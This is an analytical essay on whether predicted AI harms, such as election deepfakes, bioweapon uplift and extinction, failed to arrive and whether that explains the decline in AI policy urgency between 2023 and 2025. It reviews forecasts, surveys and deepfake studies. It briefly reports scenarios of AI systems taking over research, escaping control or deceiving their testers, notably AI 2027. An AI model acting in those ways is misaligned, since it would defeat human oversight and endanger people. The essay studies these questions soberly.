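# Predicted AI harms that did not arrive, and their part in the decline of policy urgency after 2023

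## What the claim says and what happened to AI policy after 2023

In 2023 and 2024, many of the people closest to artificial intelligence, including government ministers and the heads of companies building it, warned that it could soon do serious damage. They said deepfakes (audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen) might disrupt elections, and chatbots might help amateurs build biological weapons. They also warned that companies that let anyone download their models might give criminals dangerous abilities and have no way to take them back. By the end of 2025, most of this had not visibly happened, and many of the governments that had given these warnings were talking about AI mainly as a source of economic growth.

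Some commentators have suggested that concern about AI faded partly because the predicted harms did not arrive. Around the end of 2024, *Vibe shifts*, an article in the investors' newsletter Air Street Press, discussed why the argument over AI safety had cooled so much in a year. It said that many of the most breathless predictions "simply haven't come true", which had "likely" taken some of the panic out of the debate. AI-assisted bioweapons remained more hypothetical than real, and no election had collapsed under fake content. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the essayist Rohit Krishnan wrote in Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* that the mood had turned largely because the model disappointed people, and perhaps also because a year of constant releases had produced so few ill effects. Both writers hedge, and they describe the mood of a debate, which does not show why a president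 or a minister changed a policy.

The claim has two parts. The first is causal: the absence of the predicted harms helped cause the loss of urgency. This is true if governments would have retreated less, or later, had one of the predicted disasters struck in 2024, even if the absence of harm was not the main cause. The second is a judgement that policymakers were right to respond this way, because the absence of harm was good evidence that they had been worrying too much.

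Either part can be true without the other. A household might go five years without a burglary and cancel its insurance for that reason. The quiet years caused the decision, but it may still be a poor one. If burglars hit one house in ten on that street every year, a house has about a 59% chance of five years without a burglary, so those years are weak evidence that the street is safe. If the household instead cancelled because it ran short of money, and the street was so safe that the policy had been a waste all along, the decision was sound but the quiet years did not cause it.

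People in the real debate hold these mixed positions. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, calls the move away from existential risk "all to the good" for now, on the grounds that researchers have limited resources and artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence) is still remote. This is close to the second part of the claim without the first, because the argument depends not on the absence of disasters but on a view of what AI agents could do in July 2025, which can go out of date quickly. Miles Brundage, who runs an organisation that promotes outside audits of AI companies, takes the other side in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, an essay from early 2026. He regards 2025 as lost time, blames industry lobbying for weakening the laws that did pass, and points to the new super PACs (campaign-spending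 groups) that aim to stop AI regulation.

### The rise and the retreat, 2023–2025

The public alarm began a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It has gathered 31,810 signatures. A one-sentence statement followed on 30 May, placing the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most honoured scientists, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who lead OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement gave no date, so the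 absence of a catastrophe by 2025 does not strictly refute it.

Governments followed in the autumn. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), in which he wrote that his administration placed "the highest urgency" on governing AI safely. He used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry, to make developers of the largest models report their training plans to the government. They also had to report how they protected the finished models against theft and how the models had performed in red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its faults.

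Two days later, ministers and officials met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed a text that the UK Government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They mostly promised to learn more about the risks by building shared scientific evidence and developing tests, and to shape policies in each country accordingly. They also asked governments to consider a "pro-innovation" approach. So even at its height, much of the urgency went into research. This made the policy vulnerable if the research found little cause for alarm, and a year later Air Street Press reported that much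 of it was not very frightening.

The institutions still grew through 2024. Britain had put £100 million into a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and the United States set up its own institute. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, scientists presented an interim international report on AI safety, and more companies brought safety frameworks for their models.

The first retreat, however, came much earlier, in Europe. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, about 18 months after France itself had proposed that the Act cover those models. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, connects the reversal with the rise of Mistral, a French AI company whose co-founder Cédric O had been a minister under President Macron. The timing is hard to reconcile with a simple version of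 the causal claim, because ChatGPT was then a year old and the Bletchley summit had only just ended, leaving people little time to grow tired of waiting for a disaster.

In the United States, policy changed with the president. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Biden's order was fifty-ninth on a list of 78 orders and memoranda. Trump's stated reasons were diversity programmes, immigration and "climate extremism", and he mentioned neither AI harms nor their failure to arrive. His replacement order, published in the Federal Register (2025) at the end of the month, made "global AI dominance" the goal of American policy. It directed officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with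 that goal. Its stated reason was that existing policies acted as barriers to innovation. Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 election platform, before the election could test predictions about deepfakes. The absence of predicted harms may still have had some influence, since a promise to repeal safety rules is easier to make when no disaster is in the news, but these documents don't show it.

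The next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was renamed the AI Action Summit and had a new subject. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described it in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Participating organisations had to arrange their own sessions on security threats in hotels around the city, and discussion of the international safety report was held in a back room. "I am not here to talk about AI safety," said the American vice-president, JD Vance. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing statement. The British government complained that the text did too little on the harder questions of national security, so its refusal should not be counted as a retreat from concern about safety.

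Days later, on 14 February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK Government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, put economic growth in the headline and said that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. But the government still treated the threat from AI as real. The institute's remaining subjects were close to Bletchley's: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work "won't change". In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee on 24 February, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better fitted serious risks with security implications. In a statement to Parliament the same day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government went further and warned of risks from "the models themselves" as well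 as from people misusing them.

Policy urgency continued to decline, though unevenly, through the rest of 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a new task of guarding against foreign regulation of American technology. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI. Leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies issued a statement on AI and prosperity that, by Kraus's count, does not contain the word "safety". A voluntary pledge by AI companies to protect elections had expired at the end of 2024, and nobody at the following Munich Security Conference tried to replace it. Congress considered banning most state AI laws, but the states kept passing them, including 18 in one batch in California. Testing of models also continued, and the decline was mainly in the priority that national leaders publicly gave to AI risk and in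 their willingness to adopt binding rules.

The main rival explanations for the retreat are competition with China, the 2024 US election and industry lobbying. Kraus ranks the Trump administration's influence first and does not list the absence of predicted disasters, although he does list AI's "growing track record of success". Techdirt's *2024*, an opinion piece in the technology press, argues that campaigners overreached in 2023 and provoked a backlash. This is related to the claim about non-arrival but separate from it, because exaggerated warnings can irritate people immediately, before anyone can see whether the harm arrives.

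Concern returned in 2026, after serious incidents did occur and Congress took up the most capable models again.

### The terms of the argument

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The frontier models of 2023 were ordinary by 2025. Biden's officials needed something they could measure, so they used the amount of computation that went into training. The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Krishnan, in Freethink, calls 10²⁶ the "supposed threshold of danger" and observes that developers have since passed it without catastrophe. But the order used the figure to set when a company had to start telling the government what it was doing, so a model that passes it without causing harm does not show that a forecast was wrong.

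An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers learned in training that determine the model's answers. A company that keeps them on its own servers can block a user or fix a fault later. Once it publishes them, it can no longer do either, and a user with some skill can train the safeguards away.

*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they already had. Suppose two groups of a hundred students attempt the same laboratory exercise, one with the internet and the other with the internet and a chatbot. If 20 succeed in the first group and 26 in the second, the uplift is six percentage points. Biden's order used a similar idea when it covered models that could substantially lower "the barrier of entry for non-experts" to weapons.

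*Marginal risk* is the risk a technology adds beyond what existing technology allows. For example, a library that buys another book on picking locks adds little risk of burglary if the same instructions are free online. Marginal risk differs from uplift. A chatbot may make someone much faster at writing fraudulent emails but add little risk if spam filters catch them anyway. With a biological weapon, even a small uplift could matter a great deal, because one more successful attack might kill so many people.

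A *capability indicator* measures what a model can do under test, as distinct from harm done in the world. In early 2025, test results were improving quickly, but the predicted disasters had not occurred. In his RUSI commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh noted astonishing results in the previous three months on mathematics, coding and visual puzzles that researchers had designed to be hard for AI, and he took them as a reason to prepare. Krishnan agrees that capability rose very quickly but draws nearly the opposite lesson, that if models get that much better and nothing terrible follows, a lack of capability was never what prevented catastrophe. Much of the disagreement over policy is about which of these inferences is sound.

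### Four readings of a quiet record

A *quiet record* is a period in which a predicted harm was not publicly observed. There are four ways to read one.

Perhaps the prediction was wrong. A mechanic might hear a rattle and say the engine will fail within weeks, when the noise comes from a loose heat shield and the engine runs for years. In that case the owner had no need to worry and is right to stop.

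The prediction may also have been early. If a dentist warns that a cracked tooth will break by Christmas and it breaks the following summer, the patient who cancelled the appointment in January because the tooth was still intact made a mistake. This reading is the easiest to abuse, since anyone whose warning had no deadline can keep calling it early forever.

Sometimes a predicted harm does not arrive because precautions prevented it, though people looking back may see only that nothing happened. If this is what happened with AI, relaxing the precautions would bring the danger back. Anyone who makes this argument needs to explain which precaution prevented the harm and what would have happened without it.

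The last possibility is that the harm happened but nobody noticed. Harm can build up unseen for months and be discovered only when the damage becomes obvious. The sensible response is to look harder for it before deciding anything else.

All four readings appear in commentary on 2024 and 2025, sometimes in the same article. Air Street Press mostly treats the predictions as wrong, but it also suggests they were early by invoking Amara's law, the observation that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Krishnan holds that engineers make technology safe as they build it, because otherwise nobody would use it. He offers this as a reason not to have worried, but taken literally it implies that engineers prevented the harms. Brundage calls the misuse that AI companies have reported "the tip of the iceberg", which implies that more misuse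 has gone unseen.

The readings apply to particular harms, so a person can consistently hold that the warnings about elections were wrong and that the warnings about biology were early. More than one reading can also apply to a single case. For example, a company's safeguards may stop most amateurs while a few skilled users get through unnoticed.

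## Who predicted near-term catastrophe, and by what date

We can't fairly call a prediction wrong without knowing what it claimed would happen and by what date. Suppose three engineers look at the same river. Anna says it will flood the town by Christmas. Ben says there is a one-in-ten chance of a flood in the next fifty years. Carla says the levee is weak and the council should repair it. If the town hasn't flooded by Christmas, Anna was wrong, but one dry winter is almost no evidence for or against Ben's estimate. Checking Carla's claim requires inspecting the levee.

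People made three kinds of statement about AI and disaster: dated predictions, probabilities over a long period, and warnings with no date. Only a dated prediction can be proved wrong when a particular year passes without disaster, so the original wording matters.

### The warnings of 2023

Most of the alarming passages in the Future of Life Institute's pause letter are questions. The signatories asked about propaganda, lost jobs and nonhuman minds that might eventually replace people, and then asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Few readers can have taken these questions as neutral, but they can't be proved false as predictions can. The nearest thing to a forecast comes late in the letter, where the signatories call for institutions to cope with "the dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy) that AI will cause". They were certain that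 these disruptions would happen, but gave no date for them and no measure of their severity.

The only period the letter specifies is the six-month pause, so its statements about catastrophe could not have been proved false by the end of 2025. The signatories made one claim that people could check sooner, that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and progress over the next two years supported it.

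The extinction statement of May 2023 is even harder to score, because it calls for a "global priority", which people can disagree with but which nothing that happened or failed to happen in 2025 could refute. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, distinguished immediate risks such as misinformation from the risk that "future AIs" might threaten human existence. He also said it was "not too early" to put guardrails in place, which suggests he did not expect the disaster within two years.

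Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the UK government released three papers together, which officials described in *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. One of them, the Government Office for Science's *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, set out scenarios running to 2030 and carried a label saying that it was not government policy. Another, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, covered a shorter period and drew partly on intelligence assessments. It refers in one place to "the next 18 months", a period that would have ended around April 2025.

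The officials also assigned numerical ranges to their probability terms, as intelligence analysts often do. "Almost certain" meant a probability of at least 95%, "unlikely" meant 25–35%, and "highly unlikely" meant 10–20%. When they wrote that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025", they were therefore giving it a 25–35% chance of doing so, which is higher than the word "unlikely" may suggest.

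None of the risks they listed was a catastrophe of the kind described in the extinction statement. They expected AI mainly to make existing crimes faster and larger, especially fraud, impersonation and cyber-attacks. On weapons, they wrote that AI could help violent groups assemble knowledge for chemical, biological and radiological attacks, and that it might speed up a decline already under way in the other barriers. Neither remark was a prediction of an attack by any particular date. Their most confident claim about terrorism was that dependence on physical supplies would almost certainly remain an obstacle to sophisticated attacks. They also warned that "disproportionate public anxiety" could stop people from adopting a useful technology.

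The paper's boldest claim was that risks to political systems would grow by 2025 until they were as significant as digital risks. Events could in principle have contradicted this, but the officials gave no way to measure either kind of risk. Several of their more precise statements would have been wrong only if things had gone worse than they expected. For example, if AI had fully automated hacking in 2024, critics could have blamed the officials for complacency.

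Other people did set deadlines for particular harms. Many officials expected deepfakes to disrupt the 2024 elections. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told the US Senate in July 2023 that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast how AI would change hacking up to 2025. Each prediction can be tested on its own evidence, and its failure would not settle anything about extinction.

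### Forecasts with numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 169 people directly about catastrophe in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Some participants were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other fields. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. The participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts after arguing with one another.

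The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2030 at 0.35%, and the median superforecaster at 0.01%. For 2100 the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The median expert put the chance of AI causing extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, at 0.02% by 2030 and 3% by 2100. So the typical participant in both groups expected 2025 to pass without an AI catastrophe.

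The AI experts in the tournament did not typically expect catastrophe by 2025. At least half of the 30 who answered put the chance by 2030, five years later, at 0.35% or less. Some of the others may have given far higher figures, and opinions may have shifted after ChatGPT. Individuals outside the tournament may well have named 2025 or an earlier year in an interview or a blog post. Anyone who did was wrong, and critics are entitled to say so, but neither of the two famous statements of 2023 contained such a prediction.

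If no catastrophe occurs by 2030, that will barely count against the experts' estimate. The Brier score, a common method of scoring forecasts, squares the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Without a catastrophe, someone who said 50% would score 0.25, the median AI expert would score 0.0035 squared, or about 0.00001, and the median superforecaster would score even less. Although the experts' and superforecasters' estimates differ by a factor of 35, both scores are so close to zero that one question of this kind can hardly distinguish them.

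The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward people either, so for questions beyond 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants earn points for guessing what the other participants will say. People who did well at this tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe. Hadshar sees a difficulty in taking this as support for the sceptics, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

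In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, drawn from the shorter-range ones that had come due. Participants had underestimated progress in AI. Across three standard tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad when they did, in July 2025.

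Forecasters' short-range accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk, so it does not tell us whose view of the long-term danger to trust. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen. Over a few years in which little changes, people who expect little change will look accurate whether or not they understand the danger. The next batch of questions will be resolved in 2030.

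AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a larger and less careful exercise from October 2023, reported the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those contacted. Each participant answered one of three questions about the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% for AI advances in general, 10% for human inability to control future systems, and 5% for AI advances "within the next 100 years". The averages were higher, between 14% and 20%, because some participants gave very high probabilities.

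Only the survey question about the next hundred years has a deadline, 2123. A 5% risk spread evenly over the century is about 1 in 2,000 per year, though respondents may not have thought the risk was even, since most expected more powerful systems later. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. None of these answers could have been proved wrong by the end of 2025.

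The survey also measured concern, which is easily mistaken for prediction. When AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for false information such as deepfakes, and 73% did so for AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. In the peer-reviewed account of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that respondents might choose "extreme" because a scenario seemed likely, disastrous, or both, and that there is no way to tell which from the answers. Advocates and critics therefore both misuse the 86% if they cite it as a forecast about the 2024 elections, whether to support the forecast or to say it failed.

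Grace and colleagues also found that researchers became slightly less pessimistic between 2022 and 2023, the year of the open letters. They asked participants to suppose that AI could do every job, and to estimate the chance that its long-run effect would be extremely bad. The average estimate fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, even though participants in 2023 expected such AI sooner.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024, after the year's elections, but published the results only in September 2026. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reported in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that 1,489 people answered a question about extinction or severe disempowerment, giving a median estimate of 10% and an average of 18%. Those figures are within the range that different wordings had produced in 2023, so they don't establish a rise. Only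 about a tenth of the people contacted took part, but the results do suggest that researchers had not lowered their estimates because of two quiet years.

### Deadlines still to come

Predictions with closer dates became more prominent after 2024. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027 and begin to improve themselves very rapidly. It has two endings, and in one of them AI kills nearly everyone around 2030. The title refers to the year of rapid self-improvement, though people sometimes read it as the date of the catastrophe. The scenario has no catastrophe in 2025, and neither 2027 nor 2030 has passed.

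In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in protest at the race between them. He told the Wall Street Journal that the industry was on course for several of the more aggressive scenarios, in which things could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Because he said "could", the prediction would not be wrong if nothing happened by then. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's systems share human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%.

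Hubinger's figure is far above the tournament experts' 1.1% for extinction by 2050, and it covers a much shorter period. If both estimates describe the same world, at least one is badly wrong. Even so, Hubinger thought the more likely outcome was no catastrophe by 2036.

Others gave no date. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, but SMARTmania gives no period for his estimate.

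### Were the "doomers" wrong?

"Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. In August 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said the doomers' story had been wrong, and many people have said something similar since. The table lists the predictions and their deadlines. Its four rows on particular harms come from the British paper, because officials there specified a time period and a probability scale.

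| Speaker | Date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament participants, in Hadshar | October 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity: 0.35% (AI experts), 0.01% (superforecasters) | 2030 | Not due |
| Future of Life Institute letter | March 2023 | AI will cause dramatic economic and political disruption | None | Cannot be scored |
| Center for AI Safety statement | May 2023 | Reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | None | Cannot be scored |
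| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | October 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment: median 5% | 2123 | Not due |
| UK government, on elections and politics | October 2023 | Political risks grow to match digital ones | 2025 | No election visibly collapsed; the claim itself is hard to measure |
| UK government, on biological and other weapons | October 2023 | AI can help assemble knowledge for attacks | 2025 | No publicly known mass-casualty attack, but none was forecast |
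| UK government, on open models | October 2023 | Highly unlikely to surpass the best commercial models | 2025 | Held |
| UK government, on hacking | October 2023 | Unlikely that AI fully automates it | 2025 | Held, as far as is publicly known |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | AI takes over AI research; in one ending, it kills nearly everyone | 2027; about 2030 | Not due |
| Jacob Coxon, in Reporter.gr | September 2026 | Things could be out of control | End of 2027 | Not due |
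| Evan Hubinger, in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) | September 2026 | Human extinction: more than 10% | About 2036 | Not due |

The table contains no prediction of a general catastrophe by 2025 or earlier, so it doesn't support the charge that such predictions failed. The extinction warnings of 2023 had no date, the numerical forecasts placed nearly all the probability after 2025, and the claims about 2027 were made later. A critic can fairly say that some people were wrong about the 2024 elections or about how soon amateurs would have biological weapons, but those errors don't show that they or others were wrong about extinction.

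The charge could also mean that the doomers' theory of how AI would develop was wrong, whatever dates they gave. That is a reasonable argument, but a year without catastrophe is poor evidence for it. Testing it would require looking at what AI systems can do and how they behave, and the tournament's participants had underestimated what the systems could do.

### What critics say about undated warnings

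This defence may look too convenient. If a warning has no date, no quiet period can count against it, and the people who issued it get attention without risking embarrassment. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, made this complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*: "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments." She was speaking about claims made in September 2026, some of which had dates, but her point applies more strongly to the statements of 2023.

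She is right that an undated warning should not earn much credit as a forecast. If its supporters would count a serious AI incident as evidence for their view, they have to count each year without one as evidence against it, even if only slightly. But a warning can be testable without a date. Carla's claim about the levee has no deadline, yet a surveyor could test it in an afternoon. Long before anyone is hurt, researchers can similarly examine whether AI systems deceive the people testing them or can plan an attack. The extinction statement was too short to contain such a test, but its signatories could have supplied one elsewhere.

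The critics also say that the warnings made disaster sound imminent, whatever qualifications they included. The pause letter supports this criticism. Its signatories described an "out-of-control race" and demanded that laboratories stop "immediately", so a reader could reasonably have expected something to happen within two years. Grace and colleagues report that more than half of the AI researchers who answered a question about it in 2023 thought people's worries about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

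Journalists can also make a prediction's deadline earlier than the one the researcher gave. Hubinger spoke of extinction "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article says researchers give a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade", which would end about six years earlier, around 2030. If humanity is still here in 2031, some readers will remember a failed prediction that Hubinger did not make.

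People can want immediate action without expecting immediate disaster. A town may need to start on its levee this spring because the work takes ten years, even if the next great flood is probably decades away. Participants in the forecasting tournament reasoned somewhat similarly. Both experts and superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe by 2030 very improbable, but when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of a hundred new researchers, among threats to humanity, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

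A tenth of humanity is about 830 million people, so their 0.35% chance of losing at least that many by 2030 amounts to an expected loss of nearly 3 million lives. The superforecasters' 0.01% chance amounts to about 83,000. A government could think either figure justified considerable effort at prevention while still being more than 99% confident that no such catastrophe would happen.

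## Election deepfakes, from the 2024 warnings to the 2026 midterms

The warnings about election deepfakes were easier to check than the warnings about extinction because elections have dates. As many as two billion people were expected to vote in 2024, and if AI was going to upset one of those elections, people would know fairly soon when to look for evidence.

On 10 January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. The Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024) drew on a September 2023 survey of more than 1,400 experts, policymakers and business leaders. The category included falsehoods made without AI, and the ranking didn't measure probability. But the Forum's companion article, *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), said AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize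 societies". The Atlantic Council (2024) later quoted a Washington Post headline from April: "AI deepfakes threaten to upend global elections. No one can stop them."

### Slovakia and New Hampshire

Two incidents seemed to show that the predicted harm had already begun. On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a fake audio recording began to circulate on Telegram. In it, AI-generated imitations of Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová appeared to discuss election fraud. Both quickly denied that it was real, but Slovak law bars the media from discussing the election in the last days before a vote. The recording reached more than 100,000 people, according to CEDMO, a network that monitors disinformation in Central Europe. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military support for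 Ukraine.

Newspapers asked whether this was the first election that a deepfake had swung. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, doubt it. Part of the evidence for an effect was that Šimečka lost after leading in the exit polls, but they point out that Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and were less willing to talk to them. Exit polls are also conducted after people have voted, so Šimečka's lead should already have reflected any votes the recording lost him. De Nadal and Jančárik also list older reasons for Fico's victory, including years of pro-Russian propaganda and a government that only 18% of Slovaks trusted. A rival analysis, *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, gives the recording a key role in bringing disenchanted voters to the polls, but describes itself as speculative because so little data was available.

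The other incident took place in New Hampshire in January 2024. Two days before the state's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of homes received a recorded call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told people to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted responsibility. He said he had wanted to show the dangers of AI in campaigns, according to Nextgov's *Mastermind behind Biden AI robocalls fined $6M by FCC* (2024). He denied that the calls had reduced turnout, noting in an interview reported by Fortune (2024) that Biden had won by a wide margin as a write-in candidate. Some people may have stayed home because of the calls, but too few to change who won.

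### Counting the deepfakes of 2024

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compared the warnings with actual cases. The cases came from WIRED magazine's AI Elections Project, which collected 78 known uses of AI to make political content during elections worldwide in 2024.

The researchers checked each of the 78 cases for intent to deceive. They counted a fake recording of a candidate as deceptive, but not a parody or a chatbot's wrong answer to a sincere question. Half the cases, 39 of the 78, involved no deceptive intent. The most common non-deceptive use was ordinary campaigning. In California, for example, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to speak the words he typed. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces.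 Without them, 39 of 74 cases, or 53%, were not deceptive.

Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated what it would have cost to make something similar to each of the 39 deceptive cases without AI, by hiring a video editor, a Photoshop expert or a voice actor. Every estimate was a few hundred dollars at most. An impersonator could have recorded the Biden call in an afternoon. They also cited the News Literacy Project, which had documented false claims about the American election. It found "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or by filming actors, seven times as often as AI content. One video that WIRED had listed as AI-generated turned out to feature a hired actor. On this evidence, AI added little risk, because people could have done nearly everything they did with it in 2024 by other means.

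The study has several weaknesses, some of which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. WIRED could list only the fakes that somebody had noticed, so its list is most likely to miss successful covert ones. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which began a few months earlier, had 133 entries. The price estimates are for single items. A few hundred dollars is cheap for one recording, but at that price ten thousand versions in twenty languages would be expensive. The study also did not measure whether any of the 78 cases changed a vote.

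They had also predicted the result. When Meta, the owner of Facebook, released its language model LLaMA in 2023, they argued publicly that no tidal wave of misinformation would follow. They deserve credit for saying so before the elections, when they could have been proved wrong. But they also decided which cases were deceptive and what each would have cost, so the result would be more convincing if independent researchers reproduced it.

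The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, tracked elections throughout 2024. In an early count, which King's College London summarised before Britain's general election in July, the institute found examples of AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections. That is about 17%, but some of the 112 elections had not yet taken place, so the share among completed elections must have been higher. The institute found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" of viral AI disinformation in the American campaign than in the others it studied, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

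Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the institute had found "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful effect on any election result in 2024 (*Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*). He said there was little AI content compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed it often agreed with it already. This is weaker than evidence that there was no effect, and when the institute published its final report, Stockwell said that "there can be no complacency" (National Technology News, *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns*).

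Meta had a view of its own platforms that outside researchers lacked. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. He also reported that covert influence campaigns had gained only a little productivity from AI. Meta had an obvious interest in this result, and the figure depends on what fact-checkers chose to examine and could recognise as AI. It also leaves out other platforms. Clegg himself noted that fake videos about the American election that US intelligence agencies linked to Russia had appeared on X and Telegram instead.

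Most of this evidence comes from counting fakes, but for *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India who made political content or tried to police it. The interviews took place around the 2024 elections there and totaled 64 hours. Fact-checkers in both places had expected a flood of deceptive deepfakes but saw relatively few. Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people or flatter a candidate, and they often made their use of AI obvious. But some Taiwanese interviewees worried that propagandists could use AI to reword the same message many times so that it seemed to come from many different people, a tactic that counts of deepfakes would miss.

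### Why the fakes had so little visible effect

A fake changes an election only if someone makes it, enough people see it, some of them believe it, and some of the believers then vote differently or stay at home. AI makes the first step much cheaper, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the bottleneck has always been distribution. A campaign that spends $50 on printing leaflets and $1,000 on posting them saves less than 5% of its costs if printing becomes free.

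They add that people seek out claims that fit what they already think. Partisans don't need a polished video to believe the worst of the other side, so crude edits and even video game footage can spread well. Their opponents will probably reject the same claim however realistic it looks. More fakes therefore mostly compete for the attention of people who have already made up their minds. Stockwell's finding about the audiences for deepfakes fits this explanation. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the explanation may work best in polarised countries with close races and evenly matched parties, where voters already hear as much as they want from both sides.

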